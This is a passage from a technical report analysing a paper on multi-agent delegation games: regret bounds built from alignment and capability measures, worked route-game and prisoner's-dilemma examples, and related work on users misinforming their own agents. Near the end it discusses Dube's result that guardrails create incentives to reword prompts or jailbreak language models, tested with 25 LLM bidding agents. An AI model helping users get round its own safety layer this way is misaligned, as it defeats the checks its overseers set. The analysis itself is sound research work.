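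6. By the definition of collective capability, w(σ) is at least wε + CC · (w\* − w0). So w\* − w(σ) is at most the bracket in the cooperation term.

The argument also covers mixed strategies, because the expected payoff is an average of payoffs at single outcomes.

Only steps 2, 5 and 6 can loosen the bound, since the others rewrite the same quantity. Step 2 loses nothing if every principal values ŝ\* more than its agent does and the actual outcome less, both by as much as possible. Passenger 1 and car 1 come close to this when the actual outcome is AA. On the standardised scale, passenger 1 values BA 4/3 more than his car does and AA 1 less, a total of 7/3 out of a possible 8/3. But passenger 2 and car 2 agree about both BA and AA. Their only disagreement, of 1/3, concerns AB, which is neither of the outcomes being compared. The proof still counts it twice, multiplies it by passenger 2's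 magnitude of 3 and halves the result, which adds an unnecessary 1 to the bound (own calculation).

Step 5 loses accuracy if the principals' favourite outcome is a poor one for the agents. It loses no accuracy in the route game, because BA is one of the cars' two best outcomes. Step 6 loses accuracy when the agents do better than their capability scores guarantee. Both losses of accuracy are multiplied by r\*, so if we know which outcome the agents reached, the smallest allowed r\* always gives the lowest bound (own derivation).

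### The remainder

As step 4 leaves it, the remainder is

R(σ) = (1/n) · Σ (m̂ − r\*m) · [u_ν(ŝ\*) − u_ν(σ)]

It depends on the strategies that the agents actually play, which we may not know in advance. Sourbut and colleagues therefore derive a limit on R that depends only on the two games. First they set r\* to the principals' total magnitude divided by the agents' total magnitude, so that the brackets (m̂ − r\*m) add up to zero across the pairs.

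Next they replace each agent's standardised payoffs with μ, the preferences of the group. For each agent this changes the difference between the two outcomes by at most 2K times d, where d is the agent's distance from the group. After the replacement, every agent has the same difference between outcomes, so multiplying it by brackets that add up to zero gives zero. Only the cost of the replacement is left:

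R(σ) ≤ (2K/n) · Σ |m̂ − r\*m| · d

The bound is zero if the agents are calibrated, because then all the ratios equal r\* and every |m̂ − r\*m| is zero. It is also zero if the agents' collective alignment is 1, because then every d is zero. Otherwise, it grows as the ratios become more uneven and as the badly calibrated agents disagree more with the group.

In the route game, r\* is 4/6 = 2/3. The brackets are −1 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and each car is 2/3 away from the group, so R is at most 1.33. R is 0.67 at AA, 1.33 at AB, 0 at BA and 0.67 at BB, so it reaches the bound at AB (own calculations).

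At AB the cooperation term is zero, because the cars have as much welfare there as at BA, but the passengers lose 2. The remainder includes this effect of poor calibration.

The remainder R can also be negative. At BB with r\* set to 1, the cooperation term is 4 and R is −0.67. At AA, the cooperation term is 0.33 and R is 1 if r\* is 1/3, but the cooperation term is 1 and R is 0.33 if r\* is 1 (own calculations). The sum is 1.33 either way, so the theorem determines the total but not how it is split between the two terms.

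### The bound in the route game

We can now compute the bound at all four outcomes and compare it with the true regret. The control term is the same everywhere, because the misalignment belongs to the game and not to the way the cars play it:

(4/2) × [1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6] = 2.33

The cooperation term uses the individual capability (IC) and collective capability (CC) that the cars show at each outcome. At AB, for example, car 2 takes the road that is worse for it and has an IC of 0, but the cars reach their maximum welfare and have a CC of 1. The true regrets in the table come directly from the payoffs, and all other figures are this report's own calculations.

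| Outcome | Control term | Cooperation term plus remainder | Bound | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 2.5 |
| AB | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 2 |
| BA | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 | 0 |
| BB | 2.33 | 3.33 | 5.67 | 3.5 |

The passengers get 5 from the best outcome and 1.5 from the worst, so they can lose at most 3.5. A bound of 3.67 or 5.67 is therefore correct but adds no information. The bound is informative only at BA, where it is 2.33 and the passengers lose nothing.

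Most of the excess comes from step 2. The actual loss from replacing the passengers' payoffs with the cars' is 1.17 at AA, 0.67 at AB, 0 at BA and 0.17 at BB (own calculations), while the control term is 2.33 in all four cases.

To get a guarantee before the cars have chosen, we have to use the limit on R, which gives a worse result. The passengers could lose up to 2.33 + 0.67 + 1.33 = 4.33 with competent cars that have a CC of 0, and up to 3.67 with perfectly cooperative ones. For the cars in the paper's appendix, which have a CC of 0.5, the limit on the loss is 4, although the cars' capability scores already rule out any regret above 2.25 (own calculations).

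Dividing car 1's payoffs by 3 calibrates the cars. This removes the remainder and leads perfectly cooperative cars to BA, and the limit on their passengers' loss falls from 3.67 to 2.33. Multiplying an agent's payoffs by a constant divides its r by that constant, so the four totals in the table stay the same and the improvement comes entirely from ruling out AB.

The results so far concern the gap between maximal and actual welfare. To limit the gap between ideal and actual welfare, Sourbut and colleagues add the bound from the section on collective alignment, applied to the principals. For the passengers, this adds 0.75 to every figure (own calculation), even though their ideal and maximal welfare are equal. The agents' collective alignment score therefore affects R, while the principals' score affects how far the best available outcome falls short of the ideal.

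### Could a better proof give a smaller bound?

The route game makes the bound look careless, but we can construct a game in which it is exactly right (own construction):

| Outcome | Agents' payoffs | Principals' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 19, 19 | 18, 18 |
| AB | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| BA | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| BB | 19, 19 | 20, 20 |

Each agent does better by choosing A whatever the other does, so competent agents end up at AA. The agents' welfare at AA is 19, the maximum, so they lose nothing by their own payoffs. All four players have a magnitude of 10, so the agents are calibrated and the remainder is zero. Each agent's payoff differs from its principal's by 1 unit at AA and by 1 unit in the other direction at BB, so IA is 0.95 for both pairs. The control term is (4/2) × (10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05) = 2.

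The principals get 18 on average and could have had 20, so their regret is 2, which is exactly the bound. The bound is informative because the largest possible regret in this game is 10. No proof that uses only these measures could replace the 4 in the control term with a smaller number.

With a single principal and a competent agent, the 4 in the control term could be 2. Under the maximum norm and the midpoint shift, the agent picks an outcome with a standardised payoff of 1 for itself. The principal's standardised payoff from that outcome is at least 1 minus the distance between the two standardised payoff functions, and its standardised payoff from its favourite outcome is 1. The principal's regret is therefore at most 2m̂(1 − IA), which is half the control term (own derivation). With several agents, the 4 is needed because they can settle on a compromise that a principal values less than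 its agent does, while the principal values a different compromise more than its agent does.

### When the bound is informative

Whether the bound is useful usually depends on the size of the control term, and the most obvious requirement is high individual alignment (IA). With the maximum norm and the midpoint shift, each principal's payoffs span exactly 2m̂. The control term therefore equals the whole span between ideal welfare and the average of the principals' worst payoffs when average IA, weighted by the magnitudes, falls to 0.5 (own derivation). Below 0.5 the bound is uninformative, even for agents that are perfect in every other way. The weighted average in the route game is 0.71.

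Herrmann and colleagues found a similarly strict condition for a single principal who delegates every possible decision. The theorem likewise has to hold for every game with the given scores.

High IA isn't enough, though, because it can come from agreement about something irrelevant. Suppose the route game had a third option that ends both journeys in a crash, worth −100 to all four players. IA rises from 1/3 to 0.95 for car 1 and from 5/6 to 0.99 for car 2, because everybody agrees that the crash is terrible. But the control term also rises, from 2.33 to 5.89 (own calculations). That is small compared with the largest possible regret, now 105, so it guarantees that the cars won't crash. It doesn't limit the loss from choosing the wrong road, because at most 3.5 is at stake there.

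Differences in payoff magnitude affect the bound in two ways. If one principal's payoffs are much larger than the others', a tiny misalignment between that principal and its agent can dominate the control term. For example, passenger 2's payoffs are three times as large as passenger 1's, so car 2's small disagreement with passenger 2 contributes 1 to the bound, even though it never makes car 2 choose badly. The remainder can also be large if the ratios r differ between principal-agent pairs.

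The bound would be more informative if car 1 were repaired to have its passenger's payoffs. Both ratios would then be 1 and the remainder would be zero. BA would be the only equilibrium and would also maximize the cars' welfare. For competent cars, the bound would be 1, compared with a largest possible regret of 3.5 (own calculations) and a true regret of 0.

### What happens to K in large games

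A small K also helps, but K matters only through its product with the magnitudes. Multiplying the norm by 10 makes every magnitude ten times as large and K a tenth as large, which leaves both that product and IA unchanged.

With the maximum norm, K is 1 for any number of outcomes, and a magnitude is half the range of a player's payoffs. Adding outcomes therefore increases the product only if it increases the range.

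For the Euclidean norm, K is also at most 1, but a magnitude is the square root of a sum of squares over all outcomes, so for payoffs with a given spread it grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. Averaging the squares instead of adding them keeps the magnitudes steady, but then K grows at that same rate. Either way, if IA and the spread of the payoffs are the same, the control term is about ten times as large in a game with 1,000 outcomes as in one with 10.

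Unequal weights make this worse. If the norm gives an outcome a weight p out of a total of 1, K can be as large as 1/√p, because two players can disagree enormously about that outcome while the distance between them stays small. An outcome with a weight of 1 in 10,000 can bring K to 100 (own derivation). The constant in the EPIC guarantee of Gleave and colleagues arises for the same reason.

The table shows the effect for payoffs drawn from a normal distribution, using the Euclidean norm. The span is again ideal welfare minus the average of the principals' worst payoffs, and every pair has the same IA (own calculations, approximate).

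| Outcomes in the game | Control term at an IA of 0.9, as a share of the span | IA at which the control term equals the span |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 79% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 195% | 0.95 |

With the maximum norm, the control term at an IA of 0.9 would be 20% of the span in a game of any size. But that norm measures distance by the single worst disagreement. Larger games have more outcomes and so more chances for one bad disagreement, so IA would tend to be lower in them.

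The route game is too small for this to matter much. With the Euclidean norm and K = 1, the bound is 4.32 at AA and AB, 3.01 at BA and 6.28 at BB. Even with K = 0.87, the smallest value that works for these lists, the bound at every outcome is higher than with the maximum norm (own calculations).

### What the simulations add

Sourbut and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated games, using the Euclidean norm, with the mean as the shift. In the main experiment they varied one measure from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about 10 outcomes each. For each game, they found all the pure strategy combinations that gave the agents a welfare consistent with their capabilities, and averaged the principals' welfare over those combinations.

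Principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that alignment mattered more than capabilities, and attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games. They cite as evidence the gentler slope of the welfare curve as IA increases, but that would suggest the opposite, so they may have meant IC. They also found that collective alignment capped the principals' welfare even when everything else was nearly ideal.

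Further experiments used games with about 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, set the fixed measures to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran 10 games per step. Each principal's preferences were drawn at random with a magnitude between 0.5 and 1.5, and the principals' and agents' preferences were then adjusted until the alignment scores had the required values. The relationship between each measure and welfare still held, but the bound was looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were lower.

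We would expect both findings from the formula. Lower IA raises the control term directly, and the Euclidean control term grows relative to the payoffs as outcomes are added. The bound would be useless in games with 1,000 outcomes even with IA at 0.9, according to the estimate in the table.

These experiments can't refute the theorem, because they kept exactly the strategies that satisfied its assumptions. They can show how far typical welfare is from the guaranteed minimum, but that gap exaggerates how loose the bound is. The welfare curve is an average over games and strategies, while the bound has to cover the worst case. Even a bound that was exact for the worst game in every batch would lie well below the average welfare.

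The restriction to pure strategies is another limit. Sourbut and colleagues adopted it because nobody has a scalable method for finding every mixed ε-equilibrium. But some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. In that game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so one of them always wants to switch. In games like this, w0 is undefined unless we allow mixed strategies.

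In the 100,000 simulated four-principal games that showed the effect of uneven ratios, Sourbut and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving capabilities out. They sampled mixed strategies, including ones in which the agents' choices were correlated, and recorded the agents' welfare regret without examining its causes. They plotted the principals' regret against the agents' regret and the total misalignment, with the bound as a surface above the points.

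All the ratios r were 1 in one plot, while in others one pair had a ratio of 1.4 or 2 and the rest stayed at 1. The bound surface allowed for the losses that uneven ratios cause even where the agents' regret and misalignment are both zero. When nothing is known about collective alignment, each choice of r\* gives a different flat surface, and the lowest one at each point is the best available bound.

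All these experiments use games with random payoffs. Real games have structure (roads get slower as they fill up, for example), which could make the bound tighter or looser. Sourbut and colleagues note that assuming more about the game may allow a tighter bound, and a smoothness guarantee like those researchers use for the price of anarchy could limit the part due to individual mistakes.

### What "sufficient" needs

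Sourbut and colleagues describe solving the four problems as "both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes", in general. According to the theorem, the principals' regret is zero if

- IA is 1 for every pair,
- IC is 1 for every agent,
- CC is 1, and
- either all the ratios r are equal or the agents' collective alignment is 1.

So perfect scores on all four measures are sufficient. But if the principals disagree about anything, their agents can't have perfect scores on both alignment measures. The last condition then requires equal ratios, which none of the four measures covers, so calibration is in effect a fifth requirement.

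One property the paper requires of its measures is that maximally capable and individually aligned agents achieve maximal welfare for their principals, but its proof guarantees this only for calibrated agents.

In any one game, nearly perfect IA and CC scores are nearly sufficient, because the principals' loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − IA and 1 − CC.

How much individual capability is enough depends on the game. In a given finite game, wε approaches w0 as the agents' errors shrink to zero. But because of fragile games like the one in the previous section, no level of competence short of perfection is enough for every game.

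For collective alignment, nearly perfect scores can go with the worst possible result. Suppose agent 1 alone chooses between X and Y (own construction):

| Outcome | Agents' payoffs | Principals' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Y | 0, 1 | 0, 10 |

Each agent has its principal's preferences, so IA is 1. Agent 1 chooses X, which is best for itself and also maximizes the agents' welfare, so there is no failure of competence or cooperation. The agents' collective alignment is 0.96, because agent 1's payoffs are a hundred times as large as agent 2's, so agent 2's hardly affect the measure. But the principals get an average of 0.5 when they could have had 5, a regret of 4.5, which is the largest possible.

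The ratios r are 0.01 and 10, so the remainder accounts for the whole bound. With r\* = 0.01 the bound is about 5.0, and with r\* = 0.11, the value from the limit on R, it is 9.9 (own calculations). The theorem still holds, since it correctly allows a large loss, but we can't judge the danger from the four scores alone. Anyone who relies on them would also have to check the ratios, and agents' magnitudes are hard to observe.

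A low score on any of the measures removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause a loss. In the route game, the passengers have no regret at BA, even though car 1 has an IA of 1/3 and reaches BA only by taking the road that is worse for itself.

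## When a misaligned agent raises welfare

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents that share their principals' preferences exactly will both defect, and each principal gets 1. Suppose we replace them with altruistic agents, whose payoff is the sum of what the two principals get:

| Outcome | Principals' payoffs | Each agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 |
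| Only agent 1 cooperates | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 |

An altruistic agent gets 6 instead of 5 by cooperating if the other agent cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects. Both agents therefore cooperate, and the principals' average welfare rises from 1 to its maximum of 3. Individual alignment (IA) falls from 1 to 0.45 for both agent-principal pairs, using the Euclidean norm with the mean as the shift (own calculation).

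The faithful agents have the same conflict as their principals. The altruistic agents have identical payoffs, so their collective alignment is 1, and the best outcome is their only equilibrium.

This doesn't contradict the regret theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the loss. For faithful agents that don't cooperate, the limit is 2, which is exactly what their principals lose. For the altruistic agents, the cooperation term is 0 but the control term is about 8.5 (own calculations), so the limit is higher even though the outcome is better. Nobody in this game can lose more than 2 on average.

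The example counts against the claim by Sourbut and colleagues that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary for good outcomes. A good outcome here does not require individual alignment (IA) above 0.45. But we still need high IA for a guarantee that covers every game. In a game from the previous section, agents with an IA of 0.95 lost their principals 2, although they failed in no other way.

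Misalignment also helps here only because the faithful agents can't cooperate. If they were calibrated and had a collective capability of 1, they would reach mutual cooperation without any change to their preferences, and no such change could improve the outcome.

### How much weight on the group

An agent could also be partly altruistic. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, proposed that language-model agents sharing an environment act on a mixture of their own objective and the group's welfare, with a weight λ on the group. If we take the group's welfare to be the average payoff, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets (1 − λ) times its principal's payoff plus λ times the average. The results depend on λ as follows (own calculations):

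| Weight λ | What competent agents do | Principals' welfare | IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Both defect | 1 | Above 0.89 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | One cooperates and the other defects | 2.5 | 0.89 to 0.64 |
| Above 0.8 | Both cooperate | 3 | Below 0.64 |

The middle range also has a mixed equilibrium, whose welfare rises from 1 to 3 as λ increases. At an IA of 0.9 the agents still defect, so a small amount of altruism achieves nothing.

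Mumcu and Yilmaz derive a threshold of this kind for n agents that share a congested resource:

λ\* = (n − β) / (n − 1)

where β is the severity of the congestion. We get the same formula if one more unit of demand is worth 1 to the agent that makes it and costs the group β in total, spread equally (own reconstruction). The agent's own gain is then 1 − β/n, while the average payoff changes by (1 − β)/n, and the mixture of the two is zero at λ\*. With β = 2, the threshold is 0.89 for 10 agents and 0.99 for 100. In a large group each agent bears so little of the congestion it causes that only an almost complete altruist will hold back.

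### Altruism that backfires and malice that helps

Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2010 that altruism can also raise the price of anarchy in some congestion games. The route game shows how, because its payoffs have the structure of a congestion game. Passenger 1 values the Autobahn at 3 and the beachfront at 4, and loses 1 if he shares his route. Passenger 2 values them at 6 and 3, and loses 3 if he shares.

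If each car had exactly its own passenger's preferences, the equilibria would be BA, the best outcome, and AB, which is an equilibrium only because of ties. If both cars instead maximized the sum of the passengers' payoffs, which is 5 at AA, 6 at AB, 10 at BA and 3 at BB, neither would leave AB on its own. Car 1 would crowd passenger 2 by moving to the beachfront, lowering the total to 3, and car 2 would crowd passenger 1 by moving to the Autobahn, lowering it to 5.

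So AB is now a firm equilibrium, in which each car takes the wrong road but stays out of the other's way. A mixed equilibrium is slightly worse, with an average welfare of 2.81, which raises the price of anarchy from 5/3 to 16/9 (own calculations). The passengers would still do better than the 2.5 they get from the original cars, but worse than they might expect from cars designed to maximise their joint welfare.

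Moshe Babaioff, Robert Kleinberg and Christos Papadimitriou found the reverse effect, in which malicious players improve the result of a congestion game. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are drivers, and defecting means taking a shortcut (own construction). A third agent, whose payoff rises as the drivers' payoffs fall, can block the shortcut with a truck. The truck lowers each driver's payoff by 0.5 on any route, and by a further 3 on the shortcut.

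Blocking hurts the drivers whatever they do, so the malicious agent always blocks. If the other driver cooperates, a driver now gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other driver defects, it gets −0.5 by cooperating and −2.5 by defecting. Both drivers therefore cooperate and get 2.5 each, compared with 1 each if the malicious agent had left them alone.

### Would anyone choose an altruistic agent?

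Altruistic agents solve the prisoner's dilemma if both principals use them, but each principal has a reason not to. An altruistic agent cooperates with anyone, so a faithful agent can exploit it. Principal 1's payoff comes first:

| | Principal 2 picks an altruistic agent | Principal 2 picks a faithful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 picks an altruistic agent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Principal 1 picks a faithful agent | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

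This is the original prisoner's dilemma, with principals choosing agents instead of moves. A principal who switches back to a faithful agent gets 5 instead of 3 and raises his IA score to 1, so the switch looks like an improvement in alignment to anyone considering only him and his agent. The same argument applies to socially weighted agents, since each user would prefer everyone else's agent to have the high λ.

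The route game has no such conflict, since both passengers gain if passenger 1 replaces his car with a faithful one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, principals could avoid the problem by using agents that are harder to exploit. Suppose each principal pays his agent a fixed bonus only if the principal's own payoff is at least 3. If both agents cooperate, both earn the bonus, and neither can earn more by defecting. If principal 2 then switches to a faithful agent, that agent will defect. Agent 1 can no longer earn its bonus, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If it defects, principal 2 gets 1 instead of 3 (own calculation), but if it cooperates, the threat fails. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that contracts can support cooperation between principals if everyone can observe them.

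### Managers who don't maximise profit

Economists first studied the choice of a misaligned agent by looking at competing firms. John Vickers in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd in 1987, found that an owner can earn more profit with a manager whose goal is not to maximise profit, because the rival firm responds to the kind of manager it faces.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives figures for a case that works the same way. Two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 0.5 to make. Each firm uses a software agent and tells it what a unit costs.

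| What the agents hear | Quantities | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| Agent 1 hears 3/8, agent 2 hears 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 1/32, 1/64 |
| Both hear 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 1/50, 1/50 |

(The quantities and the second firm's profit in the middle row were calculated for this report.) An agent that underestimates the cost will overproduce, which alone would lower its owner's profit. But the other agent then cuts its output, and the owner gains more from that cut than he loses by overproducing. Both owners therefore have an incentive to understate the cost to their agents. When each responds optimally to the other's lie, both earn less than if they had told the truth.

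Telling an agent that the cost is 2/5 gives it the same objective as a manager who earns a bonus of 0.1 for every unit sold, or one whose pay depends 80% on profit and 20% on revenue (own calculation). So misinforming a software agent in this way has the same effect as hiring a manager with the wrong incentives.

Whether this raises welfare depends on whose welfare counts. The owners' combined profit falls from 0.056 to 0.040, but customers pay 0.60 per unit instead of 0.67 and buy more. Profit plus customers' gains rises from 0.111 to 0.120, out of a possible 0.125 (own calculations). In a delegation game, only the owners are principals, so this would count as a loss.

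If firms compete on price, the effects reverse. Suppose each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half of its rival's price, and production costs nothing. Honest agents charge 0.67 and earn 0.444 each. The owners do best by telling their agents that each unit costs 1/11. The agents then charge 0.73 and earn 0.463 each, which leaves customers worse off (own construction). A rival responds to a high price by raising its own, so owners want a mild agent instead of an aggressive one. This matches Fershtman and Judd's finding that owners reward managers for sales when firms compete on quantity and penalise them for sales when firms compete on price.

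All this assumes that the rival can respond to the manager's incentives. In 1991, Michael Katz examined contracts that rivals can't observe. In the simplest settings, a secret contract loses its strategic value because rivals don't respond to an instruction they don't know about, so the owner may as well have a faithful manager. People usually keep their instructions to software private too, which suggests that they have little to gain from a misaligned agent. Learning agents weaken this argument because they adapt to the behaviour a secret instruction produces, without having to know the instruction.

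### Misinforming one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan study agents that learn by regret minimisation. In the long run, such an agent does about as well as it would have done by always taking the single best action against what the others actually played. The agents' users play what Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game, where each user's move is what they tell their agent.

In one of their examples, lying leaves both users better off. The table is a reconstruction that fits their results, with user 1's payoff first:

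| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is better for user 1 whatever agent 2 does, so honest agents settle on Bottom and Left, and each user gets 2. If user 1 tells his agent that Top with Left is worth 5 instead of 1, agent 1 no longer has an action that is always best. The agents end up playing Top half the time and Left a quarter of the time, and user 1's true payoff averages 3 (own calculation).

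User 2 can then gain by telling his agent that Top with Left is worth almost 4 instead of 3. If user 1 also exaggerates more and more, play approaches Top with Right, where user 1 gets 3 and user 2 gets 4. Neither can then gain more than a negligible amount by changing his report.

User 1's first lie lowers the IA between him and his agent to 0.23, and the IA approaches 0.06 as he exaggerates more (own calculations). An agent that is almost perfectly misaligned by this measure therefore serves him better than a faithful one. An agent that always defends its user's interests can't make a concession to influence the other agent, so the user has to build the concession into the agent's preferences.

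Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player can gain by misinforming his own agent. This holds in every two-player game where he has a dominant strategy but would get a different result by publicly committing to a move first, provided he can misreport enough of his payoffs. They also find that users of learning agents do best by being honest in first-price auctions but gain by lying in second-price auctions. In standard theory, where bidders act for themselves, honesty is the best strategy in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

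### Within-range regret

A user may also lie simply because his agent makes poor decisions. In the earlier advertising example, advertiser 1 made a profit of only 1, because its agent paid 10 for a slot worth 1. Demanding a return of 2 would have raised the profit to 10.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, measures this incentive by within-range regret. This is the user's payoff from the best action he could get the agent to take by any report, true or false, minus his payoff from the action that an honest report produces, holding the other agents' behaviour fixed. For advertiser 1, it is 10 − 1 = 9 (own calculation).

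Dube's theorem states that the most a user can gain by misreporting equals within-range regret. This holds because choosing a report amounts to choosing one of the reachable actions, so the best report leads to the best reachable action. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when an honest report leads the agent to take the best reachable action.

Within-range regret differs from ordinary regret, which compares the agent's action with every action in the game. Suppose passenger 1 can choose settings that send car 1 down either road, but his honest settings lead to the Autobahn. He gets 2 and could get 4, so his within-range regret is 2. If every setting leads to the Autobahn, his within-range regret is 0, although he still gets his worst outcome (own calculation). Zero within-range regret means that the passenger can't gain by lying, even if the agent serves him badly.

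Dube compared within-range regret with ordinary regret in 60,000 random games. Within-range regret was lower in 58% of them, and averaged 1.17 compared with 1.64 for ordinary regret. The theorem held in every game, as its proof guarantees.

Dube then applies the theorem to guardrails, meaning limits on what an agent may do. Suppose an agent bids in a first-price auction for a client who values an item at 200, and the rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The best bid is 100, which gives the client an expected gain of 33.3. If a guardrail shrinks the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of its size, the agent's bid of 100 becomes 64 and the expected gain falls to 29.0. If the client instead claims to value the item at 380, the agent bids 190, the guardrail reduces this to 100, and the expected gain returns to 33.3 (own calculations).

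The general result is that a guardrail can't do all three of these things at once:

- keep the honest user from getting his best reachable action,
- leave that action available through some other report, and
- make honesty optimal.

Dube interprets this as an incentive to reword prompts or "jailbreak" a language model when its safety layer blocks an output that people could still get another way.

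Dube tested this with 25 production language models from five companies acting as bidding agents. Each model had instructions to maximise the client's expected surplus and was not told that the guardrail altered its bid. With every model, clients gained by exaggerating their values, and the best report averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value. Seventeen models gave identical results because they all bid half of the reported value.

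The experiment shows that most of the models can work out a sensible bid. Once they do, the gain from lying follows from the arithmetic of the guardrail, which Dube imposed from outside the models. As Dube acknowledges, the experiment provides no evidence about the models' own safety training.

Dube also gave five of the models a menu of permitted bids, so that they chose within the limit instead of having their choice altered afterwards. Four picked the best bid when the client reported honestly, so the client had no reason to lie. GPT-4o bid too high. Telling the models the formula and asking them to allow for it worked less well, because three of the five got the calculation wrong. A strict cap of 40 also made honesty optimal for all 25 models, but it cost the clients 16.2 on average by ruling out the best bids.

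The theorem seems to conflict with Kolumbus and Nisan's example. Their agent 1 plays Bottom, its best action against Left, so its within-range regret is 0 and user 1 should have no reason to lie. But he gains by lying, because agent 2 then stops playing Left. Dube holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, which isn't true of agents that learn from each other. We could restore the theorem by treating the entire course of play as the outcome of a report. But then a loyal agent would have to anticipate how its own behaviour changes the others', which is much more than most definitions of alignment require.

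A guardrail can also harm a group while seeming harmless to each user considered alone. Dube's example is a stag hunt, in which two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hunting hares always yields 3. If a player's partner is equally likely to do either, hunting hares is better because it yields 3 instead of an average of 2. A guardrail that rules out stag hunting therefore seems harmless to that player, but it removes the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag. If the players would otherwise have reached that equilibrium, welfare falls from 4 each to 3 each.

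Dube leaves open whether it is an equilibrium for all users to exaggerate, and how this would affect welfare. The two games from Kolumbus and Nisan suggest that the effect on welfare depends on the game. Lying raises the users' payoffs from 2 each to 3 and 4 in one, and lowers them from 1/36 each to 1/50 in the other.

### How people instruct their agents

These models assume that principals choose the agent that serves them best, but people may choose differently. In experiments that Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported in 2019, participants faced a conflict between their own comfort and a collective benefit. They cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous car in advance than when they drove themselves. The researchers' explanation was that programming makes short-term selfish rewards less salient.

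This makes IA harder to interpret, because the same person seems to have one set of preferences when driving and another when programming. A cooperative car would be misaligned with the person's preferences as a driver but aligned with their preferences as a programmer. If the programmer's preferences are the ones that count, some apparent cases of helpful misalignment are really cases of good control.

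It is unclear how far the finding extends. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, and suggests studying it through repeated interaction between people and agents. This matters for the altruistic agents in the prisoner's dilemma, because a principal whose altruistic agent got them 0 against a faithful agent may not choose an altruistic one again.

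Han and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can help a group without serving anyone's preferences well. In one experiment, a few bots that behaved partly at random improved coordination among people in a network. In repeated dilemmas, players who cooperated regardless of what others did kept cooperation going among more selfish people. Such players get low payoffs whenever somebody exploits them, so a principal who judged his agent only by his own payoff might well replace one that played this way.

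## Whether the loss can be split into two parts

A player who always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma has an individual capability (IC) of 0, because defecting would always give it a higher payoff. Yet two such players together get the best possible result for their principals. Because an IC of 0 can accompany the best outcome, it is harder to divide a loss between control and cooperation.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

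- The four measures can vary independently of one another.
- Together, the measures limit how much the principals can lose.
- Any given loss divides into a part that control failures caused and a part that cooperation failures caused.

Sourbut and colleagues prove the claim about the limit, but their proof of independence has a gap. They don't make the claim about causes, though it's natural to read it into a bound with a control term and a cooperation term.

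### The independence proof

The proof takes the measures one at a time. To change individual alignment (IA), it leaves the agents' payoffs alone and gives the principals new payoffs at the required distance from them. This step is sound because the agents' behaviour doesn't depend on the principals' payoffs. To change collective alignment (CA), the proof gives the agents new payoffs, then adjusts the principals' payoffs to restore the old IA. For individual capability (IC) and collective capability (CC), Sourbut and colleagues keep the game the same and assign a new value, arguing that these scores describe how agents play and not the game itself.

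But both scores describe the same play. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's IC is one minus its probability of cooperating, whatever the other agent does. The probabilities also fix the agents' welfare, and with it their CC (own calculations):

| IC of both agents | Probability of cooperating | Welfare | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.145 |
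| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

So the two scores aren't independent in this game. We can calculate CC from the two ICs, and CC improves as the ICs get worse.

More generally, if every agent has an IC of 1, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium and can't do better than the best equilibrium. CC then measures only whether they have avoided the worse equilibria. A different game with the same alignment scores and several equilibria might allow more combinations, but the proof doesn't construct one.

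There is a smaller gap where CA is 0. With the Euclidean norm, this happens only if the agents' welfare is the same in every outcome (own derivation). No way of playing is then better for the group than any other, so there is nothing for CC to measure.

### The clash in the worked example

The paper's example has the same problem. It gives car 1 an IC of 0.9, car 2 an IC of 0.7 and the pair a CC of 0.5. The Autobahn is always the better road for a car, so these ICs mean that car 1 takes it 90% of the time and car 2 takes it 70%. The cars' welfare is then 3.25, which is a CC of 0.25. If the cars never erred at the same moment, welfare would rise to 3.4 and CC to 0.4, so they can't reach 0.5 (own calculations).

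The appendix nevertheless lists strategies that give the cars a welfare of exactly 3.5. In all of them, one car takes the Autobahn at most half the time. In some, car 1 takes the beachfront more than half the time, although it is supposed to be 90% competent. The printed formula for car 2's probability also has a 4 where it should have an 8.

### A repair and what it costs

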